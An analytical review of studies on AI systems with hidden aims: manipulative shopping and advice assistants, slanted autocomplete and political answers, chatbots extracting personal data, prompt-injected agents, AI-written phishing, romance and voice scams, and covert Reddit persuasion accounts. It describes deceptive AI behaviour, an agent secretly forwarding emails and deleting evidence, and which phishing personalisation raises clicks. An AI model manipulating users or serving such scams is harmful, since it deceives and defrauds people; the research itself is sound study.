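In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative assistant and 59.6% with the one that also had a list of tactics. For personal problems, the figures were 42.3% and 41.5%, compared with 12.8% for the neutral assistant. For the neutral assistant in shopping, the paper's abstract gives 35.8%, but its results section gives 28.3%, which matches the reported effect sizes.

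Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm without special tactics. But their manipulative assistant also had information about the person's personality traits and instructions to consider their vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. Comparing it with the assistant that was also given a list of tactics therefore shows only that adding the list made little difference. The assistant with the list used urgency in 3% of its shopping responses, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about deadlines.

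The shopping scenarios resemble covert advertising, in which a company sets its assistant to favour a product without telling the customer. If the results carry over to real shopping, the company would not need expertise in psychology to write the instructions. But participants were spending imaginary money on products without names or brands. A real shopper could look up the product or ask a friend, and would have more reason to do so.

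Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust AI too much on financial questions because they think it is objective, and rely more on intuition in personal matters. Their design does not test this explanation, because the shopping and personal scenarios differ in much more than how objective an assistant seems. The association between trust in AI and harmful financial choices could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). The assistant with the list of tactics invented information in about 4% of its shopping responses, which could mislead people even if no bias were involved.

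### Slanted help with writing

A writing assistant can influence people without giving them advice. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3 that continued their sentences. Hidden instructions made these suggestions argue either for or against social media.

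People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in a given sentence. Laziness alone does not explain this, since they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the assistant still influenced people who took four to six minutes over the task. The assistant also shifted people's opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided.

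Jakesch and colleagues offer three explanations. The suggestions may contain arguments that people had not thought of. People may treat the assistant as a social partner and adapt to its view. Or they may infer their opinion from what they have just written, which resembles commitment bias. The researchers doubt that new arguments explain everything, because the slant appeared from people's first sentence instead of building up. This is weak evidence, since the assistant could suggest a persuasive point or supply the wording in that first sentence. The experiment did not vary the three mechanisms separately.

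A later study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University makes the commitment explanation less likely. Its topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education, and voting rights for people with felony convictions (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that attitudes moved towards the AI's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They moved even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, who cannot have been staying consistent with words borrowed from the AI.

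The suggestions also had a stronger effect than a static list, so it seems to matter that they appear while people are working out what to say. People may pay more attention to an argument at that moment. An experiment could test this by having some people copy out the suggestions, others read them at the same pace, and others write about something else while the same text appears.

### Slanted answers about politics

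In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or neither. Participants first used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than standard marriage. Four in five began by asking what the topic was. In a second task, they played a mayor dividing spare funds between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, and the model commented on their plan.

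The slanted models changed the budgets of people in both parties. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model moved an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget out of education and 5.5 into veterans' services. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model moved 6.6 points out of public safety and 5.0 into education. On the obscure topics, the slanted models had a significant effect in only five of eight comparisons with the neutral one, partly because the neutral model also moved people in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals tend to support, so the liberal model had little further effect.

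Fisher and colleagues point to people's view of LLMs as authoritative and objective, and to framing, in which people decide differently depending on which aspects of a choice are stressed. According to GPT-4's labels of the budget conversations, the slanted and neutral models used similar persuasion techniques, including appeals to authority, but differed more in framing. For example, the conservative model talked about security and the liberal one about fairness.

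However, the researchers did not vary framing separately from the rest of the slant. A conversation only about crime also gives people different information from one only about schools, so the budgets might have changed without any framing effect.

An experiment with no hidden aim shows how to isolate the effect of framing. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had a chatbot put six classic decisions to 1,648 people and randomly varied the wording. In one, the chatbot gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. In others, it described an option, such as a job, either neutrally or as what the person already had. People's choices showed a framing effect and status quo bias, the tendency to stick with the existing option.

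Pilli and Nallur also varied the conversation before the decision. Some people answered easy yes-or-no questions, while others had to keep track of several musicians whose pay and ratings the chatbot described only relative to one another. The harder conversation strengthened the biases in some decisions. The experiment did not try to steer anyone, but an assistant with a hidden aim could exploit this effect by tiring a customer out before presenting an offer with one option already selected.

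### Chatbots that collect personal details

The hidden aim can also be to obtain information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) told 502 people only that the study was about the experience of using a chatbot. Some people used an ordinary chatbot, and the others used one instructed to extract personal data by one of three methods. The "direct" chatbot asked for the data, while the "user-benefits" chatbot first answered the person's question and then asked. The "reciprocal" chatbot did the same but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

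All three chatbots collected more personal information than the ordinary one. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed some, compared with 24% of people who saw a voluntary form that promised a more personalised chat. Most of the information was fairly harmless, most often age, hobbies and country, but some people mentioned their health or income.

Comparing the user-benefits and reciprocal chatbots comes close to testing reciprocity, because the main difference is the reciprocal one's added social behaviour. The reciprocal chatbot collected significantly less data, although it should have collected more if that behaviour made people disclose more. It did gain trust, since people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and saw less risk in it than in the direct or user-benefits ones.

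Participants also seem to have been more honest with the reciprocal chatbot. The researchers identified 40 people who had given false details, for example by comparing their answers with the recruitment platform's records. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefits chatbots and only 4 to the reciprocal one. A count of disclosures includes these false details, so it exaggerates what the more intrusive chatbots obtained. Zhan and colleagues regard the reciprocal strategy as the most effective because it obtained personal information while people saw little risk in it. But the strategy combined sympathy, stories and a promise of confidentiality, and the promise might make people more honest even if they don't feel they owe the chatbot something in return.

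### When someone else controls the assistant

An assistant may also deceive its user because an outsider has tampered with it. This risk has grown with AI agents, which read files, send emails and carry out other tasks. An attacker can hide instructions in a document, for example, and an agent that reads the document may follow them.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents on realistic office, health and software tasks. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV led the agent to favour that applicant. The researchers point to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. They also suggest that fluent, confident behaviour makes agents seem credible and that people apply social rules of trust to them. People who approached the agent sceptically noticed attacks more often, while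 those who trusted the AI to be correct were more likely to miss them.

This fits automation bias but does not isolate it, because Li and colleagues did not randomly make some people more trusting or give anyone the same bad recommendation from a human colleague. Some attacks also leave users so little to notice that even an unbiased person may miss them, such as when an agent secretly forwards private emails and then deletes the evidence. Delegating work would be pointless if people had to redo all of it, so the question is whether they check too little for the risk they face.

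### How many people noticed

Most people did not notice the hidden aim, but the researchers measured noticing in very different ways.

| Experiment | What counted as noticing | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---:|
| Sabour and colleagues, shopping, hidden incentive | Unprompted comments about a hidden motive | 13% |
| Sabour and colleagues, shopping, incentive and tactics | Unprompted comments about a hidden motive | 29% |
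| Sabour and colleagues, personal problems | Unprompted comments about a hidden motive | 8% to 10% |
| Jakesch and colleagues, model shared the writer's view | Denying that the suggestions were balanced | 10% |
| Jakesch and colleagues, model opposed the writer's view | Denying that the suggestions were balanced | 30% |
| Fisher and colleagues | Answering that the model was likely or definitely biased | 54% |
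| Li and colleagues | Perceiving the attack | 8.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Correctly identifying the attack | 2.7% |

Unprompted comments probably understate suspicion, because people may not mention their doubts. A direct question about bias can overstate suspicion by prompting it. The 54% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of people who suspected the neutral model.

The Google DeepMind researchers asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the chatbot was balanced and objective, not whether they had detected a hidden goal. On policy, the average was 3.70 for the chatbot with only a goal and 3.50 for the cue-heavy one, so people leaned towards thinking that both were fair. In health, the averages were 2.48 and 2.64 respectively.

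In the shopping scenarios, the list of tactics more than doubled the share of people who mentioned a hidden motive, without leading more people to a harmful option. A company that wanted to steer customers quietly might therefore do better without the tactics. The writing experiment suggests that people notice a slant mainly when they disagree with it, as they did with sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots.

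Noticing an AI's slant may not protect people much. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the AI influenced people who detected the slant and those who did not. But their groups were small, and those who noticed the slant may have done so because they received the most one-sided answers, which could hide a protective effect. The Cornell experiments avoided that second problem by randomly assigning people to be told that the AI would be biased, or had been. Telling them did not reduce the shift in their attitudes, as the researcher Mor Naaman explains in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

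That result raises doubts about how much secrecy adds, at least for writing suggestions. But a general warning is different from learning an assistant's exact aim. Researchers could give everyone the same slanted shopping advice and tell a random half that a particular seller is paying for it. The disclosure should greatly reduce the advice's effect if people follow it because they take the assistant for an impartial expert, but matter much less if they follow it because the product sounds good.

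## Trials of AI-written phishing and romance scams

Phishing emails also have a hidden aim, and researchers can test them by sending them to real inboxes and recording who clicks the link. These trials are closer to real fraud than conversations with paid participants. But the emails usually differ in topic and sender as well as in who wrote them, so researchers can seldom tell from a higher click rate which bias was responsible.

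### A field trial at a German university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested four kinds of phishing email on 7,741 university employees. Some got a generic email that either a human or an LLM had written. Others got an email that LLMs had personalised using public information about them, for about $0.03 each. A researcher with phishing expertise wrote personalised emails to another 100 people, spending about seven minutes on each.

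| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails because it divides those clicks by the number of emails sent. The table uses the number delivered for every rate. The two generic emails had a combined click rate of 3.9%, so the researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the rate.

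That comparison exaggerates the effect. The personalised emails went only to people with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any, who clicked less often. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click. Among comparable people, the personalised emails were therefore clicked about 1.8 times as often as the generic ones, a difference of 4.5 percentage points (rough 95% interval 2.3 to 6.8).

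Some of that difference may come from the emails' topics. The human-written generic email was about resetting a password, and the AI-written one invited recipients to take a survey about communication at the university. The personalised emails mostly offered opportunities such as conferences, seminars and research collaborations. An academic might find a conference more tempting than a survey even if the invitation contained no personal details.

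The generic emails, a rough test of whether AI writing helps by itself, showed no sign that it did. The AI-written email got slightly fewer clicks than the human-written one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the idea that good prose only removes reasons for doubt, since a well-written human email also gives readers few reasons to doubt it.

The AI's emails were least effective on the people with the longest profiles. The click rate was 12.7% among people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% among those with the longest. Generic emails got clicks from 5.5% of this last group, so personalisation added almost nothing. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models kept less closely to the facts when they had a lot of text to summarise, but the emails to this group reused only slightly less of the profile than the emails to the other groups.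 People with long public profiles may also get more unsolicited invitations and be quicker to ignore them.

The human expert's emails were more than twice as effective as the AI's, but one person wrote them all, and they reached only 99 people. They took nearly 12 hours to produce and got 24 clicks, while the AI's emails got 330. A scammer who wants as many victims as possible may therefore do better with the AI's less convincing emails. The researchers used fairly small, freely available models, so the best current models would probably narrow the gap.

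Only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed a survey about why they had clicked. Respondents who had clicked on an AI-personalised email rated curiosity well above avoiding trouble as a motive, and reported little pressure. The answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't support the idea that urgency drove the clicks.

### Trials with volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found much higher click rates with models from 2024. They recruited 101 people in and around universities, telling them the study was about targeted marketing emails. A generic email adapted from real spam had a click rate of 12%. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI had personalised, and 56% for AI emails that humans had checked and sometimes edited.

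Each group had only about 25 people. For a proportion $\hat p$ of $n$ people, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The percentages correspond to 14 of 26 people for the AI emails and 13 of 24 for the experts' emails. The formula gives ranges of 35% to 71% for the AI and 35% to 72% for the experts. Heiding and colleagues say that the AI performed "on par" with the experts, but the trial might well have missed a difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

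A mistake also kept the link from appearing as intended in 11 of the experts' 24 emails. Yet 72% of the people who got these emails clicked, which implies 8 of the 11, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). The experts might have done worse than the AI if all their links had appeared correctly, though with so few people the difference in click rates could be due to chance.

The large difference between the AI emails and the generic one is much more certain, but it has several possible causes. The AI emails were more personal, covered different topics and deliberately used several of Cialdini's principles. When the researchers asked people why they had trusted or distrusted their email, about 40% of those in the two AI groups said that personal details had made them trust it more, compared with about 20% of the experts' group and nobody in the generic group. People praised the presentation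 of the AI's and the experts' emails equally often, so better prose does not seem to have given the AI an advantage.

These rates vary widely between trials. In an earlier one led by the same researcher, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) sent emails to 112 people. Click rates were 19% to 28% for generic emails, 30% to 44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% for emails that humans designed using a set of rules for exploiting cognitive biases. AI-written emails had caught up with the experts' by the later trial, but partly because a smaller share of people clicked on the experts' emails. The 2023 result suggests that designing an email around biases can make it much more effective, but it does not show which bias mattered, because the rules cover everything that makes an email credible and relevant.

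Reuters journalists worked with Heiding to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. The journalists had chatbots write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. About 11% of the volunteers clicked. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, followed a link to a discount programme and could not explain why, saying "I don't really need a discount." The test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not that AI makes phishing more effective.

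### Why click rates differ so much

Part of the variation comes from whether a click rate counts people or emails. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the older volunteers received 268 emails in total, 12 of which got a click. The click rate was 11% per person but only 4.5% per email. Carrier Management compares the 11% with 5.8% from Proofpoint, a cybersecurity firm whose clients sent millions of test scams to their own employees. The 5.8% is a share of emails, so the comparison makes the AI's emails look about twice as effective as ordinary test scams, although they got slightly fewer clicks per email.

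| Trial | What recipients had been led to expect | Result for AI-written emails |
|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues | Phishing training over the next few weeks | 10.4% of personalised emails |
| Heiding and colleagues (2026) | Marketing emails based on their interests | 54% of people, with one personalised email each |
| Heiding and Lermen | Emails for a study of behaviour | 11% of people, or 4.5% of emails |

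Participants' expectations probably explain much of the gap between the two university trials. The German employees had been warned about phishing and told to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite earlier research in which people clicked more without a warning. The American volunteers had agreed to receive emails about their interests, so an unexpected message about their field was roughly what they had signed up for. Truth-default theory predicts a difference in this direction.

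The emails also differed in how well they suited their readers. One American volunteer wrote that they were looking for a job and had a background in biomechanics, so a relevant research opportunity was hard to ignore. The older volunteers received offers that could have been sent to almost any pensioner.

This may also explain why experts clearly beat the AI in Germany but only matched it in the American trial. The German expert wrote a separate email to each person and competed against small models. The American experts described one cross-disciplinary project meant to appeal to many people, while a stronger model wrote about each recipient's own work.

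None of these rates measures how many people would lose money. Heiding and colleagues estimate a scammer's expected income from one email as

$$\text{income}=p\times q\times m$$

where $p$ is the probability of a click, $q$ is the probability that a click leads to a payment, and $m$ is the amount. They take $m$ to be $136. Nobody has a good estimate of $q$ for fraud, so they borrow rates from legitimate online marketing, which run from 0.6% to 7.9%. With the middle value of 2.35%, a click rate of 54% is worth about $1.73 per email. But $q$ varies 13-fold within that range, while personalised AI emails raised clicks less than fivefold. The researchers' estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable therefore depends heavily on what happens after the click, which they did not test.

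### What personal details do

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of personal detail in AI-written emails. The researchers told 180 American workers that they would be judging simulated phishing. Each person rated up to eight emails and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. The least personal emails mentioned only the person's employer. More personal ones added their name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project.

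People said they would open the link in 31.9% of emails at the lowest level and 43.0% at the highest. The middle levels did not differ clearly from the lowest. These are intentions, and people who know that every email is fake may choose differently at work. The two percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.6. Francia and colleagues report 2.29 because their model compares emails within the same person, which usually gives a larger ratio when people differ a lot in how readily they click.

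The coworker's name seems to have mattered most. At the highest level, people said they would open the link in 47% of the 300 emails in which a named sender mentioned their coworker. The reported percentages imply that they said so for only 12 (21%) of the other 58 emails at that level. But the model chose whether to mention the coworker, so the two sets of emails may have differed in other ways.

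Personal details could also backfire. One person became suspicious because an email mentioned lesson plans, which their job did not involve, and another because the email named a team that did not exist. In people's explanations, about two-thirds of the comments on personal details or relevance were favourable and a third were unfavourable. Vigilance theory predicts this mix. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), the AI-written emails that people rated as more personalised also seemed less suspicious to them (a correlation of −0.49), but the researchers did not vary personalisation separately from other factors.

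Other cues had mixed effects in the explanations that Francia and colleagues collected. Participants said urgency made an email more convincing in 43 comments and less convincing in 39. Comments on the sender were slightly more often unfavourable than favourable, although some participants cited an official title as a reason to comply. Tone and style also drew more criticism than praise. One participant took stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" as a sign of a scam.

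Personal details made the chatbots' political arguments only very slightly more persuasive. Someone who gets a work email has to decide whether it is genuine, and a detail that few outsiders know is evidence that it is. A political argument does not depend on the sender being genuine, and a figure about hospital waiting times is no more likely to be true because the chatbot knows the listener's age and job. The listener usually also knows that someone is trying to persuade them, so the details have no false identity to support.

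Trusting such details made sense when they took effort to find. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a person and write a comparable email by hand, and their AI did it for about four cents. If fraudsters include such details as often as genuine senders do, the details will stop being evidence that a sender is genuine, as polish did in the earlier example.

Details can also make an offer more attractive, as the curiosity of the German recipients and the job-seeker's comment suggest. Researchers could separate the two effects by varying independently whether an email contains information that outsiders rarely have and whether its offer suits the recipient. A colleague's name should increase clicks even on a dull request if details work mainly by making the sender's identity believable. If relevance matters more, a suitable offer from a stranger should get nearly as many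 clicks as one that names a colleague.

### A week of texting

Unlike a phishing email, which can succeed in a single careless moment, a romance-baiting scam requires a relationship with the victim. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage of such a scam with 22 people. The researchers told participants that they would text two people for a study of how relationships form online, but one partner was an AI system. Participants agreed to text each partner for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The conversations stayed platonic, and both partners followed the same general approach to building rapport. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

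Participants reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human (p = 0.004) and a stronger sense of connection (p = 0.020). The AI also had a higher overall trust score (p = 0.007). The difference in perceived reliability was less clear (p = 0.076). Ten people (46%) installed the AI's app, compared with four (18%) who installed the human's.

The Wilson formula gives an interval of about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human. These intervals overlap, but they ignore the fact that the same people received both requests. In a paired comparison, only those who installed one app and not the other are informative. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six installed only the AI's and nobody installed only the human's. The probability of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, is

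$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^6\approx 0.03$$

if neither partner was really more persuasive. If just one of those four had refused the AI's app, the split would be 7 to 1 and the probability 0.07. If all four had refused it, the split would be 10 to 4 and the probability 0.18. The difference in installations is therefore suggestive at best, while the difference in trust is better supported.

The partners also recommended different apps with different pretexts. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, so some people may have preferred the tool itself. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and many work under threat. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest, so those who remained may have been people who particularly enjoyed texting.

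Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages, and their comments suggest that its attentiveness was a large part of its appeal. One described it as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say", and another found its company "almost addictive". These comments are consistent with liking and perhaps reciprocity, since people may feel that they owe something to a partner who has listened to them all week. However, the AI could answer at almost any time, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of contact rather than its quality.

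Commitment may also have made people more willing to agree. Someone who has confided in a partner for a week has already acted like a friend, and refusing a small favour would be inconsistent with that. But every participant spent a week with both partners, so the experiment does not show whether the time itself made people more willing. Researchers could test commitment by having the same AI make the same request of some people after one day and of others after seven, with equal amounts of conversation. They could test attentiveness by making the AI equally friendly to everyone but having it follow up on what people had told it in only half the conversations.

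The result seems compatible with the experiments in which warmth did not make an argument or a piece of advice more influential, because friendship is a good reason to try a free app that a friend recommends but has little bearing on whether a flood barrier is worth the money. For the same reason, the app result is limited evidence about fraud, since a person may install a game for someone they have known for a week and still refuse to send them $5,000. Even in the scam compounds, senior human staff take over when it is time to ask for money, according to workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed.

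Some participants briefly suspected that they were texting an AI. One became suspicious because the replies were so "nice and caring", asked about it, and believed the answer that the partner was typing between work projects. The AI once forgot a participant's name, but the participant accepted its apology for being forgetful. These episodes closely match truth-default theory, in which weak suspicions soon pass.

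When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome reinterpret earlier oddities as obvious signs. Hindsight may explain why the signs felt obvious, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained real clues. Participants apparently had little reason to look for them until they learned that one partner was an AI.

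### Phone calls

AI can also make scam calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had 240 people each play a secretary at an invented company and answer three calls. AI systems made all the calls without telling participants that they were automated. Two callers made innocent requests, and the third tried to obtain fictitious confidential information. Depending on the group, the third caller posed as an IT specialist, a human resources employee or the chief executive of a partner company.

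Overall, 52% of participants gave away the information. The rate was 77% among people asked only to act professionally and 33% among those given the strongest warning about such calls. The reported counts imply that the rate also varied by request, with 61% giving out the chief executive's direct phone number, 50% the secretary's social security number and 44% the secretary's password. People evidently did not obey all official-sounding callers equally, but the callers' roles and stories differed along with the requests.

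The disclosure rates are probably higher than they would be in a real office, because participants were protecting invented information for an invented employer and their instructions cast them as someone who helps callers. The trial had no human callers for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI is better or worse than a person at getting people to disclose information. Authority is a plausible reason for the disclosures, but the trial did not test the same request from a caller who claimed no official role.

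Listeners may have little chance of telling from the voice alone that a caller is a machine. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam openings to 22 people. Humans and AI voices read the same scripts, including the same "um"s and pauses. Listeners identified the speaker correctly 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They often took hesitation and emotion as signs of a human, but these cues could not help much because both kinds of speaker had them. The below-chance score may partly reflect the recordings, since there were only two human readers and people reading out a scripted "um" can sound artificial. The experiment also did not test whether listeners would do what a caller asked. Someone who recognises a synthetic voice might still comply, because real companies use automated calls too.

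## Scams and influence campaigns observed in the world

Researchers wrote or commissioned every message in the trials above, so the results cannot show how criminals and propagandists use AI on their own. Interviews with scammers, complaints from victims, archived comments and AI companies' investigations can show this, and they concern real money and people who never volunteered for a study. But nobody assigned the cues at random, and the evidence covers only workers who got out, victims who complained and propagandists who left traces.

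### Inside the scam compounds

Besides running their week-long texting experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-baiting scams, mainly in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims.

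The fraud has three stages, called Hook, Line and Sinker. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two. In the Hook, workers send "wrong number" texts or make contact through dating profiles. They quickly find out the person's job, family, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts.

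Scammers have therefore selected their victims, partly for loneliness and lack of scepticism. Herley argued that scammers can make this selection for free by sending an absurd email. The compounds make it by talking to people. It is profitable for a scammer to keep talking as long as the probability of a payment, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of the conversation. If AI cut that cost by 90%, scammers could profitably pursue people who were a tenth as likely to fall for the scam.

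The Line stage depends mainly on liking. For weeks or months, workers send frequent personal messages, mirror the victim's interests and pretend to confide in them. A trafficking survivor described playing a successful woman in the beauty industry. The persona was attractive, and it also gave victims less reason for doubt, because most men would not ask for details of her work and her apparent wealth suggested that she was not after their money.

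In the Sinker stage, senior staff take over and bring the victim onto a fake investment platform. The victim makes small early gains and can often withdraw real money. The scammers then press the victim to invest larger sums quickly. When the victim tries to withdraw these larger sums, the scammers invent fees, account freezes or system errors to extract more money.

The scammers are willing to pay out a small withdrawal to gain trust, so this otherwise sensible way to test an unfamiliar platform doesn't expose the scam.

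The fees look like a clear use of sunk cost, since victims pay more instead of accepting that their earlier money is gone. But someone who still half believes in the platform may have a better reason to pay. If $p$ is the probability they give to recovering the displayed balance $B$, paying a fee $F$ is worthwhile on average when

$$p\times B>F$$

If a victim sees a balance of $200,000 and is asked for a $10,000 fee to withdraw it, paying is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of receiving the money is above 5%. The victim's mistake may therefore be believing that the balance is real. Researchers could test for a sunk cost effect by comparing victims who saw the same balance and faced the same fee. If sunk cost mattered, those who had deposited more of their own money should have been more willing to pay.

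From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to rewrite drafts in a chosen style, to translate, and to draft replies from the chat history. They also used face-swapping software for short video calls that seemed to confirm the persona's identity. If the 34 had been a random sample, the result would imply with 95% confidence that at least 92% of all such workers use ChatGPT. But the researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and some may have worked in the same compounds.

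OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) supports their account, describing scammers who used ChatGPT to produce messages that might be "more engaging and less obviously non-native". Replies based on the chat history can also provide the attentiveness that participants praised in the texting experiment.

More ambitious uses were less common. Under 35% of the 34 interviewees described practices such as generating varied opening messages or having one worker use AI to chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported that AI ran the whole Line stage. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models.

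The compounds leave the final extraction to their most skilled staff because one error can waste weeks of work. This stage also requires them to improvise, read the victim's emotions and manage the fake platform. Gressel and colleagues suggest the scam may be suited to full automation, but expect humans to keep handling the last stage. The interviews show AI helping to build liking, while people handle the early wins, the deadlines and the fees.

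### What the loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes how cryptocurrency investment scams work. Criminals contact victims by text, social media or dating app, show them fake profits, and charge taxes and fees when the victims try to withdraw money. These scams were the largest source of reported losses in 2025, at $7.2 billion.

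IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than was lost in 2024. It also began to count complaints that mention AI, and received 22,364 of them. These accounted for $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses, though the share varies considerably by type of fraud.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses ($ million) | Losses in complaints that mention AI ($ million) | Share |
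|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 3,047 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 2,135 | 19 | 0.9% |
| Romance and other abuse of personal trust | 929 | 19 | 2.0% |
| Impersonation of government | 798 | 7 | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 20,877 | 893 | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal usually poses as an executive or a supplier to get a company to transfer money. AI can easily write such an email, but the recipient is unlikely to know that it did. Victims are more likely to suspect AI when they see a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. The shares in the table may therefore depend as much on how visible AI is as on how often criminals use it.

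The FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the AI label can also cover too many complaints, because IC3 applies it to any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint about losing money on a fake "AI trading robot" would seem to qualify even if a human wrote every message.

Suppose AI plays a part in a share $s$ of losses. Let $d$ be the proportion of those losses whose victims mention AI, and $f$ the proportion of all other losses whose victims mention it for some other reason. The share that IC3 labels is then

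$$sd+(1-s)f$$

If nobody mentions AI wrongly ($f = 0$), a labelled share of 4.3% could equally mean that AI was involved in about 9% of losses, with half of those losses labelled, or in 86%, with only 5% of them labelled. Both estimates fall if $f$ is above zero. The interviews suggest that AI is used heavily and rarely detected, at least in romance-baiting scams, but they can't be used to estimate a percentage across all fraud.

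The label also doesn't show that AI makes scams more costly to victims. Complaints that mention AI involve an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. However, investment fraud, which causes unusually large losses, accounts for 19% of complaints that mention AI and only 7% of all complaints. Among investment complaints alone, the average loss is about $145,000 for those that mention AI and $119,000 overall.

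Many victims never complain to the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports an estimate of total losses by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, based on the IC3 data. The group's total and its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud are both about 7.1 times the FBI's figures, so it appears to have scaled up both by the same factor. That would allow for victims who do not report a fraud, but not for those who report one without knowing that AI was involved.

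Yearly totals of reported losses are also not enough to show whether chatbots increased them. Losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then by between 21% and 33% a year. Cryptocurrency and the pandemic may have driven the earlier growth, and AI may have kept later growth from slowing further.

"Distress" scams are a well-known use of AI but account for very little of the money reported lost. A caller imitates a relative in an emergency, sometimes with a cloned voice, so that affection and urgency leave the victim little time to check. Victims reported losing just over $5 million this way in 2025, less than a tenth of one percent of that year's cryptocurrency investment losses. Most people can send far more money over several months than in the few minutes a panicked relative may take to act.

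### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Scammers' chats are mostly private, but a large collection of arguments posted covertly by AI accounts is public. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to these posts. For each post, their system generated 16 possible replies and an AI judge picked one. Some replies used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had inferred from their earlier posts.

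The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The moderators then released the comments.

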